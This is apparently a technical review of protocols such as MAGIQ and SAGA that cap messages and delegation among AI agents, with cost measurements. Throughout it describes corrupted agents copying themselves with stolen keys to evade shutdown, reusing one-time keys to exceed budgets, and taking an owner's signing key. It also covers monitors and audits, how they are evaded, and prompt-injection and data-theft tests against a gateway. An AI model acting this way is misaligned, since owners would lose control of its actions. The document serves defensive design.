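The published proof describes the simulators but leaves the detailed argument that no observer can detect them to a longer version of the paper.

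### Where the ideal system and the protocol disagree

The ideal two-agent session and the real protocol count messages differently. In the ideal session, the referee keeps one counter, which goes up with every request and reply, and compares it with the smaller budget. The real protocol has a separate chain for each agent.

Suppose both budgets are 10. In the ideal system, the referee ends the session after about 10 messages in total, split evenly between requests and replies. In the real protocol, each agent can send 10 messages, which leaves nine requests and nine replies after the opening exchange. A task that needs eight of each would finish in the real system and fail in the ideal one. The observer could tell the systems apart even with two honest agents, which contradicts the theorem as written.

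This looks like a mistake in the model rather than a way to cheat. Giving the referee two counters would fix it. The ideal composed session is already closer to the protocol, because its total goes up once for the first request to each helper and once for every reply.

The ideal system also gives the attacker too much power by letting it replace a corrupted agent's policy, including its message budget, before the session begins. Read literally, the theorem protects the hotel agent's own limit from a corrupted planner but doesn't guarantee the traveller's limit. The real protocol enforces the traveller's limit in a two-agent session, because a corrupted planner can't forge the signature on it. A better model would let the attacker change only the time limit, which the owner's signature doesn't cover.

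The same rule applies to composed sessions, where the referee's count is reliable but the attacker may choose the limit that the referee compares it with. The model for changing plans therefore rules out 120 messages on a budget of 40 only if the attacker leaves the limit at 40.

### Owners, certificates and signing software

Avizheh and colleagues trust all users, although their example of why accountability is needed is a malicious user whose agent asks for help with attack code. An owner's budget can restrain an agent that has escaped the owner's control, but not a dishonest owner. A dishonest traveller could sign a budget of 4,000 messages, leaving the hotel agent protected only by its own owner's limit.

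The software that signs budgets also has to be protected from the agent. Avizheh and colleagues assume that trusted hardware does this, but their experiments put the user and the user's agents on the same device. If the hardware protection is missing or fails, an agent that can run commands on that device might get the signing key and authorise any number of messages. Keeping the key on a separate device would reduce this risk.

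A dishonest certificate authority could certify an attacker's key as the traveller's. The attacker could then sign budgets in the traveller's name, and the hotel agent could not detect the fraud from the certificate.

### Copies of an agent

Syros and colleagues consider an attacker who instructs an agent to copy itself, on the same device or someone else's, and gives the copy its keys and tokens. The attacker might also give those keys to a different agent. Either way, the recipient can act as the original agent, but the two share a single quota.

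MAGIQ's fixed plan has the same advantage. Every copy of the planner holds the same eight chains, and each chain works with only one helper. Copies working at the same time can use up the 40 messages faster, but they can't get honest helpers to accept more. The changing plan lacks this protection because copies can use the same one-time key with different helpers.

Copies also make an agent harder to shut down. Uninstalling the planner from the traveller's laptop does not affect a copy on another machine. The traveller also has to deactivate the planner at the Provider, which stops every copy from making new contacts.

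An honest hotel company may also run 20 copies of its agent under one name to handle demand. If each copy keeps its own records, a corrupted planner could show the same authorisation chain to all 20 and send 10 messages to each, for a total of 200 on a budget of 10. The copies therefore need a shared record of authorisations, sessions and counts.

MAGIQ's specification also leaves it unclear whether one agent can use another's authorisation. In the description of agent discovery, the Provider's signature covers the name and key of the agent that asked for contact. The appendix and the receiving agent's instructions for checking the signature both omit the name and key. If the signature doesn't cover them, an agent that the hotel agent's owner has excluded could present an authorisation that the Provider issued to the planner. An implementation should therefore include both in the signature.

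### SAGA's eight attack tests

Syros and colleagues tested SAGA by writing eight adversarial agents:

| What the attacker tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Connecting without a valid TLS certificate | The receiving agent rejected the connection |
| Connecting without a one-time key or token | The receiving agent ended the session |
| Using an expired or used-up token | The receiving agent closed the connection |
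| Posing as another agent with that agent's signed details | The signature didn't match the attacker's own details |
| Using a token issued to another agent | The access key in the token didn't match |
| Contacting an agent whose policy excluded it | The Provider refused to supply a one-time key |
| Registering copies of itself | The attacker failed the check for a human user |
| Using its own valid token | The attacker got through until the token ran out |

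These tests show that the software performs the checks in its specification, but they show less about attackers who pass those checks. The threat model includes an attacker with several identities, but Syros and colleagues don't list this capability for any of the eight tests.

### Many identities under one owner

Syros and colleagues argue that SAGA prevents attacks with multiple identities because every agent must have a unique, registered identity. That requirement stops two agents from registering under the same name, but it doesn't stop one person from registering twenty agents under different names.

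The Provider counts contacts separately for each pair of agents, so each of the twenty would get its own allowance. Since each agent's name includes its owner's account name, the Provider could add a counter for each owner.

An owner could get around this counter by opening more accounts. Both systems rely on an outside identity service to check users. Confirming that an account belongs to a real person doesn't rule out that person having other accounts, so the protection depends on how strictly the service enforces one account per person.

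A private calendar agent is fairly safe, because its owner can list the few people who may contact it. A hotel agent that serves the public has to accept strangers, so its owner also needs a limit on total contacts from everyone.

### A dishonest Provider

SAGA and MAGIQ both assume that the Provider follows the protocol but may try to learn from the information it handles. In MAGIQ, the Provider sees which agents ask to contact each other and how often. Avizheh and colleagues try to limit what it learns but don't analyse how much it could infer.

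In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) examined what happens when an attacker takes over part of SAGA's Provider, looking at the component that handles requests, the component that decides who may contact whom, and the database. They carried out 16 successful attacks in six classes, all against SAGA, so the last column below is inferred from MAGIQ's design.

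| Class of attack | Example | Would it carry over to MAGIQ? |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting a user out | Changing the user's password during registration | Yes |
| Removing accountability | Registering a user without checking for a real person | Partly, since MAGIQ also expects the certificate authority to check |
| Stealing private data | Copying email addresses and passwords | Yes |
| Blocking an owner's control | Ignoring a request to deactivate an agent but reporting success | Yes |
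| Allowing forbidden contact | Giving an attacker all of an agent's one-time keys | Yes, by signing extra authorisations instead |
| Preventing permitted contact | Using up an agent's allowance too quickly | Yes |

Forbidden contact does the most damage to a budget. Suppose the hotel agent's owner has uploaded 100 one-time keys to SAGA, and each key yields a token that allows 10 requests. If the Provider gives an attacker all 100 keys instead of one, the attacker can make 1,000 requests instead of 10. The Provider can't raise that total, because it can't create keys that carry the owner's signature.

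MAGIQ has no such batch of keys, so a dishonest Provider could sign any number of authorisations and remove the limit on sessions. The Provider couldn't raise the number of messages in a session, because the owners' software signs that number. The traveller's total of 40 would also still apply under the fixed plan. But an attacker with a registered account could sign new budgets for their own agent and keep opening sessions with the hotel agent.

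The hotel agent's owner could prevent this without relying on the Provider. In MAGIQ, the owner's software signs a new chain for the hotel agent's replies in every session. It could count these signatures and refuse to sign a sixth for the same partner. The hotel agent would have to tell the software who the partner is, because the end of a chain doesn't reveal it.

### Replication and monitoring

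Laws and colleagues tested several ways to protect the Provider. The strongest is to run copies of it on several machines and accept a decision only when enough of them agree. This blocks every class of attack except data theft, which remains possible because each copy has access to the data. The Provider needs four copies to tolerate one compromised copy, compared with three to tolerate an ordinary crash.

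Replication reduced the Provider's throughput on the most common type of request to about 1% of ordinary SAGA's, a serious drawback for a Provider with many customers. The delay per task grew by a smaller factor, from about 0.3 seconds to 2.5 in tests with agents in Europe and Asia. Laws and colleagues also propose a hybrid that uses replication for the most sensitive agents and methods with less overhead for the rest.

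Trust can also be spread across organisations. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes an architecture that backs agents' identities and task-specific credentials with a permissioned ledger, a shared record that only approved parties can maintain. This would reduce reliance on one company for identities, but somebody would still have to keep the session counts for a budget.

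Monitoring has much less overhead and kept about 95% of SAGA's throughput. The cloud operator compares each request sent to the Provider with the resulting change in the database. If the Provider tells an owner that it has deactivated an agent but the database doesn't change, the monitor raises an alarm. In the tests, the monitor allowed 100 milliseconds for a matching change to appear and caught every attack after a short delay.

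This moves the trust from the Provider's software to the operator that monitors it. The monitor needs to read decrypted traffic, which can include passwords. It offers little protection against an attacker who works for the operator and has access to the monitor.

### Auditing by users

Users can also check the Provider themselves by sending requests whose correct answers they already know. For example, an owner can register two agents whose policies forbid contact and then ask the Provider to connect them. If it agrees, it has failed to enforce the policies. SAGA kept about 85% of its throughput when these audits made up a quarter of the load.

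The auditor runs four checks in each cycle of the design. It tries to register a user with invalid credentials, tries to reach an agent after revoking it, and requests one forbidden contact and one permitted contact.

Suppose the auditor makes m checks every δ seconds. The Provider misbehaves on each check with probability α, and a check detects misbehaviour with probability q. If the checks are independent, the chance that all m miss is (1 − αq)^m, so the expected time to detection is

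δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m)

With four checks every 15 seconds, a 10% attack rate and checks that never miss an attack, this gives

15 / (1 − 0.9⁴) = 15 / 0.3439 ≈ 44 seconds

The auditor has about a 19% chance of finding nothing in a minute, after 16 checks, and needs 11 cycles, or 2 minutes 45 seconds, to reach a 99% chance of detection. If the Provider never tampers with identity checks, only three of the four checks are useful, and the expected detection time rises to 55 seconds.

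An attacker who attacks less often can last much longer. The expected time is more than 6 minutes at an attack rate of 1% and about an hour at 0.1%.

The formula also assumes that the Provider treats auditors like everyone else. Laws and colleagues recommend that auditors use ordinary accounts and software, vary their timing and imitate normal behaviour. This makes auditors hard to identify, but a Provider that attacks only one victim doesn't need to identify them. If it gives one attacker extra sessions with one hotel agent and treats everyone else correctly, α is zero for every auditor and the audits find nothing. The tests didn't cover this case, because the simulated Provider attacked all users and agents indiscriminately. Counting sessions in the hotel owner's own software would reveal the extra ones.

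Once somebody detects an attack, the operator can restore the Provider from a clean copy. In SAGA, the attacker may still have one-time keys taken before the repair, so owners should also replace any keys their agents haven't used.

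## Measuring the cost of enforcement

Enforcing a budget with MAGIQ adds very little time to a task. In tests by Avizheh and colleagues, enforcement took about a fifth of a second when two agents worked together, while their language models took at least seven seconds. The signatures cause more trouble because each signing key takes about 36 seconds to generate, can sign only a fixed number of times, and becomes unsafe if restoring a backup erases the record of what it has signed.

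### Computation and data

Avizheh and colleagues compared MAGIQ with SAGA on a 16-core workstation and averaged the results over 100 runs. SAGA's keys use Curve25519, a common elliptic curve. MAGIQ signs with XMSS and runs over a version of TLS that includes post-quantum algorithms. The table's row for opening a session shows the combined work of the Provider, both agents and the user's software.

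| Operation | MAGIQ | SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a user (user's side) | 36,215 ms | 2.34 ms |
| Registering an agent (user's side) | 36,002 ms | 15.09 ms |
| Registering an agent (Provider's side) | 5.4 ms | 212.85 ms |
| Opening a session | 17.33 ms | 6.46 ms |
| Each message (initiator) | 0.03 ms | 1.44 ms |
| Each message (responder) | 0.03 ms | 0.26 ms |
| Data sent to open a session | 88.65 KB | 2.12 KB |
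| Data sent per request | 0.56 KB | 0.59 KB |

Generating an XMSS key takes about 36 seconds. A new user with one agent needs two keys, so registration takes about 72 seconds, and each further agent adds 36. After registration, every operation in a session takes less than 5 milliseconds.

MAGIQ uses more computation than SAGA to open a session but less for each message. By these figures, its total is lower once a session reaches seven requests. A session of ten requests takes about 18 ms of computation in MAGIQ and 23 ms in SAGA.

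The amount of data is a clearer disadvantage. MAGIQ sends about 42 times as much as SAGA to open a session, mostly certificates and signatures. For the travel planner, three sessions and 40 messages come to roughly 290 KB. This would matter mainly for agents that have slow connections or open sessions constantly.

### A formula for the overhead

An agent has to return to the Provider whenever it needs a new session. Avizheh and colleagues calculate the resulting delay as

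overhead = (round trip + cryptography) × ⌈m / Q_max⌉

The round trip is the time a message takes to reach the Provider plus the time the reply takes to come back. The agent makes m requests in total and at most Q_max per session, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number of sessions.

With the initiator in Europe and the Provider on the US west coast, each session adds 0.176 seconds. For 100 requests, the formula gives:

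- Q_max = 10: 0.176 × 10 = 1.76 seconds, or 17.6 ms per request
- Q_max = 50: 0.176 × 2 = 0.35 seconds, or 3.5 ms per request

A limit of 50 therefore saves about 1.4 seconds compared with a limit of 10. 100 requests would take about 17 minutes at the pace of the calendar agents that Syros and colleagues tested, so speed is a poor reason to choose the larger limit.

The formula slightly understates the number of sessions, because MAGIQ's opening message makes no request. 100 requests therefore need 12 sessions and 2.1 seconds with a limit of 10, or 3 sessions and 0.53 seconds with a limit of 50. The formula also counts only one round trip to the Provider, so an agent that has to set up a new TLS connection first will wait longer.

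Avizheh and colleagues report that the cryptography takes 20.33 ms per session, but the operations they list for opening a session add up to 17.33 ms. The discrepancy hardly affects the result, because the round trip to the Provider accounts for about nine-tenths of the delay. A 10 ms round trip would reduce the overhead to about 30 ms per session.

### Three tasks with two and three agents

The researchers timed agents on three tasks: scheduling a meeting, preparing an expense report by email, and writing a text together. They assumed the initiator was in Europe, the other agents in Asia and the Provider on the US west coast. MAGIQ added 0.176 seconds with two agents and 0.336 seconds with three. The table gives the total time for each task, including language model and network time, and MAGIQ's share of that total.

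| Task and model | Two agents | MAGIQ's share | Three agents | MAGIQ's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, GPT-5.4 | 13.6 s | 1.3% | 52.7 s | 0.6% |
| Calendar, GPT-5.4-mini | 12.4 s | 1.4% | 44.5 s | 0.8% |
| Calendar, Qwen-3.5 | 8.6 s | 2.0% | 25.8 s | 1.3% |
| Email, GPT-5.4 | 14.8 s | 1.2% | 49.2 s | 0.7% |
| Email, GPT-5.4-mini | 9.7 s | 1.8% | 36.1 s | 0.9% |
| Email, Qwen-3.5 | 8.4 s | 2.1% | 33.2 s | 1.0% |
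| Writing, GPT-5.4 | 31.8 s | 0.6% | 68.3 s | 0.5% |
| Writing, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.5 s | 1.5% | 12.0 s | 2.8% |
| Writing, Qwen-3.5 | 12.0 s | 1.5% | 39.0 s | 0.9% |

Several of the paper's summary claims don't match its data. It puts the two-agent overhead at "well under 2%" of total time, but the share reaches 2.05% for Qwen-3.5 on the calendar task and 2.10% on email. For two older models, it reports an overhead of less than 0.8% of the language model's time on both tasks. The figure is 0.5% for GPT-4.1-mini on the calendar task, but 0.99% for GPT-4.1 on email. The paper also calls the two-agent and three-agent overheads "identical", although the three-agent overhead is 1.9 times as large.

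One result in the three-agent data looks like a copying error. GPT-5.4-mini's language-model time on the writing task is 10.421 seconds with both two and three agents, but adding the third agent at least doubled the time in every other case. Without that result, MAGIQ's share with three agents never exceeds 1.3%.

SAGA's overhead with two agents was 0.165 seconds, 11 ms less than MAGIQ's. The two systems' times for opening a session also differ by 11 ms, so the comparison probably leaves out per-message work. For ten requests, that work would add about 17 ms to SAGA's overhead and less than 1 ms to MAGIQ's, making MAGIQ slightly faster.

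MAGIQ's share will grow as language models get faster, because the trip to the Provider takes the same time regardless of the model. If Qwen-3.5 ran ten times faster on the two-agent calendar task and nothing else changed, the share would rise from 2% to about 9%. The delay would still be under a fifth of a second.

### What the tests left out

The tests involved at most three agents, but Avizheh and colleagues also calculated the orchestrator's workload for up to 15 helpers. If the orchestrator started a new session with each of 15 helpers every minute, it would spend about 175 seconds a day on cryptography. Hour-long sessions would reduce this to 3 seconds. These figures exclude network delays, which accounted for most of the overhead in the tests.

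All the three-agent tasks followed a fixed plan, so the results don't include the overhead of the one-time keys that MAGIQ needs when a plan changes, or of the secure record of which keys the planner has used. The tasks were also short. The overhead in the two-agent tests is for a single session of up to ten requests, so those tests don't show what happens when an agent runs out of messages halfway through a job and has to open another session.

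The researchers also didn't measure how the system performs under attack. A responder spends 4.71 ms on a genuine request to open a session. If rejecting a forged request took as long, about 210 forged requests a second would fully occupy one processor core. An implementation could reject many forgeries sooner by checking the Provider's signature first, but this would need testing.

The tests leave out the network delay of running each user's signing software on a separate device from the agent. If the round trip between each agent and its user's software took 100 ms, opening a session would take about 200 ms longer, more than doubling the overhead.

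### Why MAGIQ avoids ordinary signatures

A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to work out a private key from an RSA or elliptic-curve public key. An attacker could then sign a budget of 4,000 messages in the traveller's name, and the hotel agent would accept it. XMSS depends only on hash functions, which quantum computers weaken much less.

This threat is less urgent for budgets than for secrets. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, but forging a budget for a trip that has already ended would achieve little. The owner mainly needs to replace the signing keys before anyone can break them. Old signatures matter more if someone wants to use them as evidence in a later dispute.

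Official deadlines reflect this difference. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that US agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. NIST, the US standards institute, will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), and disallow all quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms after 2035, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026).

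### The price of XMSS

MAGIQ uses the XMSS-SHA2_16_256 version of XMSS. The 16 is the height of the key's tree, so each key can produce 2^16, or 65,536, signatures (Huelsing, 2018, *RFC 8391*). Avizheh and colleagues describe its security level as 256 bits, which applies to attacks with ordinary computers. The level against quantum computers is 128 bits.

A taller tree allows more signatures but takes longer to build. The table compares four versions in the standard. The last column gives the estimated build time on the researchers' workstation, calculated by scaling MAGIQ's 36 seconds in proportion to the number of hashes each version needs.

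| Version | Signatures per key | Size of each signature | Time to generate a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height 10 | 1,024 | 2,500 bytes | 0.6 seconds |
| Height 16 (MAGIQ) | 65,536 | 2,692 bytes | 36 seconds |
| Height 20 (recommended default) | 1,048,576 | 2,820 bytes | 10 minutes |
| Four layers of trees, total height 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 9,893 bytes | 2 seconds |

A supply of 65,536 signatures will last one traveller for years, but a Provider signs an authorisation for every session. If 100 agents each open a session every minute, the Provider signs 144,000 authorisations a day. Signing them takes only about 7 minutes of computing time, but a key like MAGIQ's would run out in 11 hours. A busy Provider should therefore use the layered version, even though its signatures are almost four times as large.

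The limited supply of signatures also matters more than speed when deciding what to sign. The user's software takes 1.55 ms to do its part in opening a session. If signing a message took about as long, signing all 40 of the planner's messages would add only about 60 ms and would prove what each one said. But the planner's key would then run out of signatures after about 1,600 trips. The same timing supports having the user's software sign a new chain whenever the planner finds another helper, since this would add little delay if the planner and the user's software run on one device.

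Reusing part of a key is the more serious danger, and restoring an old backup can cause it with the traveller's XMSS key as well as the planner's one-time keys. If the traveller's laptop breaks after signing budget 520 and is restored from a backup made after budget 500, the next budget reuses the one-time key from budget 501, which may let somebody forge a budget.

The hardware modules that Cooper and colleagues require for US federal users prevent this by keeping keys out of backups. MAGIQ's tests used a software library on a workstation, so they don't measure how fast a system with such modules would be. The ban on exporting keys also makes it hard to recover when a module breaks. After industry complaints, Moody (2024) announced in *Update on SP 800-208* that NIST planned to allow exports with additional safeguards.

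Signatures that don't need a counter would avoid the problem. MAGIQ's version of TLS already uses one such scheme, ML-DSA, and NIST has also standardised a hash-based one. Its signatures are larger, but for an agent on an ordinary laptop, larger signatures are better than relying on nobody ever restoring a backup. Avizheh and colleagues didn't test either scheme for signing budgets.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

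On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

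The companies didn't name the affected algorithms, so it is unclear from the statement whether SAGA's Curve25519 keys are at risk. Still, the statement strengthens the general case for designing new systems around post-quantum cryptography, as MAGIQ does.

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that Anthropic published theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, including ML-KEM, which MAGIQ uses, but that they are not serious enough to stop using the algorithms. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. MAGIQ's TLS connections combine ML-KEM with an older key exchange based on Curve25519, so an eavesdropper would have to break both.

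An attacker who managed this during a session could read the random values the two agents exchange, calculate their session key and alter the planner's messages. The hotel agent would still stop at its limit of 10 messages, because the attacker couldn't forge the traveller's XMSS signature on a larger budget.

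## Other ways to enforce a budget

MAGIQ needs signatures and hash chains because no single party in its design sees all the planner's messages. If every message passed through one trusted program, that program could count them. Other designs use a list of permissions signed by the owner, anonymous tokens, a counter kept in a chip, or a charge for each message, and each requires trust in a different party.

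### A gateway that sees every message

A gateway is a program that all traffic must pass through. The traveller's gateway would start a counter at 40, subtract one before forwarding each of the planner's messages, and stop forwarding when the counter reached zero or 30 minutes had passed. All three helpers would share the same counter, so nobody would have to divide the budget in advance.

The gateway can enforce the budget only if the planner has no other route to the helpers. The network has to block direct connections. The gateway should also hold the keys that the helpers accept, so that a copy of the planner on an attacker's machine would have no keys to use.

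*Bounded Agents* describes a gateway that checks an agent's actions against a signed record of what the user allowed. The record sets ceilings on delegation depth, total potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations of actions across domains, and computing cost. It doesn't limit messages, but a gateway could enforce a message limit in the same way.

When an agent delegates, the new agent's limits can't be higher than its parent's, and whatever the parent has already used counts against them. If the planner has used 10 of its 40 messages when it calls the hotel agent, the hotel agent can send at most 30. The paper proves that delegating never increases what an agent can reach, but the proof covers only a single chain from parent to child. Several agents called at once could together exceed the total, so the gateway has to use one counter for all of them.

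Most of the paper's tests concern permissions:

| Test | What it concerns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 99 scenarios with chains of 2 to 8 steps | Permissions and budgets | The gateway made the expected decision in all 99 |
| Three money transfers with a limit of two | Budgets | The gateway blocked the attempt to exceed the limit |
| 544 attempts to steal data | Permissions | None succeeded |
| 510 directly harmful actions | Permissions | 60.4% succeeded |
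| 609 attacks inserted into an agent's work | Permissions | 18 succeeded |

The gateway stopped data theft by prohibiting combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an outside email. This depends on a complete list of dangerous combinations. When one pair was missing from the list, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded. A message counter needs no such list, but it can't distinguish a theft from a booking. The permission checks also lowered the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approval and 13.9 without it.

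One attack succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it in another, because the gateway starts a new record for each session. A message counter that restarted with each session would have the same weakness.

The checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an idle laptop, excluding network time. A gateway on the planner's machine would therefore barely slow the planner down, but an attacker who took over that machine might also control the gateway.

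Outsiders have to rely on the gateway's log. In *Bounded Agents*, each log entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Deleting the newest entries leaves no trace unless the operator regularly publishes the latest hash elsewhere.

### Dividing a budget inside one system

In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan describe how an orchestrator can divide its budget among worker agents by giving each a contract with its own limits. The workers' budgets can't add up to more than the orchestrator's. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10% to 15% in reserve and returning whatever a finished worker hasn't used to a common pool. For the trip, the planner could reserve 5 messages and allot 15 to flights, 10 to the hotel and 10 to the calendar. If the hotel agent's conversation took only 7, the flight agent could use the other 3. MAGIQ's fixed plan can't reassign messages this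 way.

After every action, a monitor outside the agents adds up what each agent has used and stops any that has exceeded its limit. The monitor can't interrupt a call to a language model, and it can count the call's tokens only when the call ends. In one trial, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

That trial was one of 50 in which three agents researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. Ye and Tan report no violations of the rule for dividing the budget. But the software checked the rule when it handed out the shares, so this result shows that the shares added up correctly, not that every agent stayed within its share. The agent that used 56,000 tokens exceeded its share.

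Their largest experiment had one agent write code and another test it and request changes. The agents attempted 70 programming problems, once with a contract and once without:

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | None | 50,000 |
| Maximum rounds of revision | 6 | 3 |
| Agents told what remained | No | Yes |
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

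The token limit can't have caused the 90% saving in tokens. The reported average and variance imply that no run with a contract used more than about 30,000 tokens, so none reached the limit of 50,000. The saving must have come from the other differences, such as fewer rounds and the information about the remaining budget. The contracted agents solved five fewer problems, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

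None of the eight agent frameworks that Ye and Tan compared had built-in contracts of this kind, although all of them could limit rounds and time. An owner who wants one limit on the total used by a whole team of agents may therefore have to add the accounting.

The hotel agent's owner can run a gateway too. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for giving agents access to tools, requires servers to limit requests for each combination of key and network address. One aim is to stop a thief from using a stolen key to copy data quickly. If the server counts every combination separately, a thief with ten addresses gets ten allowances, so the server should also limit the total requests made with each key.

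A gateway also needs a limit to enforce. *RATION* (2026) has a language model extract limits from the user's request, including a maximum number of calls. It instructs the model not to add restrictions the user didn't state. "Book me a trip to Lisbon" would therefore produce no message limit at this step, so the owner would still need to set a default.

### Signed delegation documents

A signed document can carry an owner's instructions to another company without a shared gateway. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes that users sign a receipt before an agent starts work. The receipt lists permitted and prohibited actions, gives a start and end time, and includes a hash of the operator's instructions to the agent. A tamper-evident log stores the receipt. If the operator later changes the instructions, the hash no longer matches and the agent must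 refuse to act.

The receipt has no field for a number of messages. The protocol comes closest to counting them with a risk score that the agent's software updates during a session. Taking more than 50 actions in a session adds 15 points, and repeating one type of action more than ten times in a minute adds 25. By default, a score of 40 requires the user's approval and a score of 70 blocks the action. A planner that sent 1,000 messages at five a minute would get only 15 points from these two checks.

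The protocol's pseudocode also contains what looks like an accidental budget. It rejects any receipt already presented in the same session, which would limit each receipt to one action, but Nelson describes the check as blocking only simultaneous uses.

Receipts improve on MAGIQ's treatment of time because the user signs the end time, so a corrupted agent can't extend it. Nelson recommends allowing up to five minutes for clock errors, so some services might accept a receipt with a 14:30 deadline until 14:35.

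An agent can issue a narrower receipt to a sub-agent, and by default this delegation can go at most three levels deep. The proposal *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) also sets a maximum depth that no sub-agent can raise. Neither limit restricts the number of sub-agents at each level, so delegation can still branch widely.

Nelson submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is one person's proposal rather than an agreed standard (*Individual Submission — draft-nelson-agent-delegation-receipts*). The June 2026 version expires on 15 December 2026.

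### Adding a shared counter

A signature shows that the traveller approved 40 messages but not how many the planner has already sent. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, calls a signed budget without a counter "replayable budget metadata", because an agent can present the same document repeatedly. Schrock's proposal combines the signed document with a shared database that tracks spending:

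remaining = total − consumed − reserved

Each action goes through three steps:

1. The service asks the database to reserve part of the budget. The database checks the remaining amount and makes the reservation in one indivisible step.
2. Just before the action, the database checks again that nobody has revoked the budget and that the reservation hasn't expired. It then moves the amount from "reserved" to "consumed".
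3. Afterwards, the service records the result. If nobody can tell whether the action happened, the amount stays consumed.

Suppose the planner has one message left and sends requests to the flight and hotel agents at the same moment. Both agents ask the database for the last unit of the budget. The database approves the request it processes first and refuses the other, so the planner stays within its total even though the two agents never contact each other.

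The database handles delegation similarly. When a parent agent gives a sub-agent 7 messages, the database subtracts 7 from the parent's balance, so the parent can't give the same 7 to another sub-agent. The shrinking ceilings in *Bounded Agents* don't prevent that reuse.

Schrock's proposal enforces the total only if every service uses the same database, because it doesn't prevent double spending across separate ones. The flight, hotel and calendar agents would therefore all have to check the traveller's database before accepting a message. At the distances in MAGIQ's tests, two round trips per message would add about 12 seconds over 40 messages, compared with a fraction of a second for MAGIQ. The proposal is an individual draft, last updated in September 2026, although a prototype exists.

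### Anonymous tokens

The hotel agent's owner may want to limit each customer without learning who the customer is. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how Privacy Pass could do this for AI agents. The company that runs the customer's agent checks the customer's account and allows, for example, 100 tokens an hour. An issuer signs each token without seeing it, which is called a "blind" signature, and the agent uses one token with each request.

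A toy version of RSA, a common method, shows how this is possible. The issuer publishes the numbers 55 and 3 and keeps 27 secret. All results are remainders after division by 55.

1. The planner picks 9 as its token and 2 as a random disguise. It calculates 9 × 2³ = 72, which leaves 17, and sends 17 to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs by raising 17 to the power 27, which leaves 8, and returns 8.
3. The planner removes the disguise by dividing 8 by 2. The signature on its token is 4.
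4. The planner gives the hotel agent the pair (9, 4). The hotel agent calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves 9, so the signature is valid.

The issuer saw only 17 and 8, so it can't recognise the pair (9, 4) later. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

A hotel agent that remembers spent tokens won't accept one twice. But as Cloudflare describes the system, each service checks only its own record of spent tokens. Honest users avoid spending a token at two services because the services could compare records and link the visits. A corrupted planner has no reason to protect the traveller's privacy, so it could give the same 40 tokens to all three helpers and send 120 messages in total. The helpers would need a shared list of spent tokens to prevent this.

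Two newer designs replace the batch of tokens with one reusable credential:

- Anonymous Credit Tokens contain a hidden counter. After each request, the service returns a new credential with a lower count. The planner has to wait for it before making another request, so it can't talk to several helpers at once on one credential.
- Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) allow simultaneous requests. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, specify a credential that a client can use a fixed number of times without anyone being able to link the uses. Cloudflare notes that this number applies separately at each service, so a limit of 40 would allow 120 messages to three helpers even if the planner followed the rules.

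In both designs, a service needs the issuer's private key to check a credential. This suits a company like Cloudflare, which protects many websites, but competing travel companies would be unlikely to share a private key.

ARC's future is also doubtful. The IETF working group stopped developing it in July 2026, according to the IETF's record for *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). The group hadn't found an attractive version that would prevent quantum computers from linking uses. This affects *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an April draft that uses ARC to limit individual agents but allows other methods.

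That draft also states that anonymous authentication can't support lists of allowed or blocked users. MAGIQ's rules about who may contact whom depend on knowing the agents' identities, so anonymous tokens could replace its message count but not those rules. The tokens are better suited to a public service that accepts requests from strangers.

### Counters in trusted hardware

A secure chip can keep an accurate count even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Suppose the traveller's laptop has a chip that holds a signing key and a counter. For each message, the planner gives the chip the recipient's name and a hash of the text. The chip checks that the counter is below 40, adds one, and signs the name, the hash and the new count together. Honest helpers reject any message without a valid signature or with a count they have already seen.

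This solves several problems that MAGIQ leaves open. A copy of the planner on another machine doesn't have the key, so it can't start a second count. The three helpers share one total without dividing it in advance. The signature also covers the text, so the hotel agent can prove what the planner's machine sent, which it can't do with MAGIQ's shared-key tags.

The chip has to store the counter in memory that nobody can reset or restore from a backup. The traveller's signed budget also has to specify one chip and one task, and the chip has to record which budgets it has accepted. Otherwise, the planner could load the same budget into two chips, or into one chip twice.

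The helpers have to trust the manufacturer's statement that the key is inside a genuine chip running the right program. A chip is safer than ordinary software, but researchers have extracted secrets from several kinds of supposedly secure hardware.

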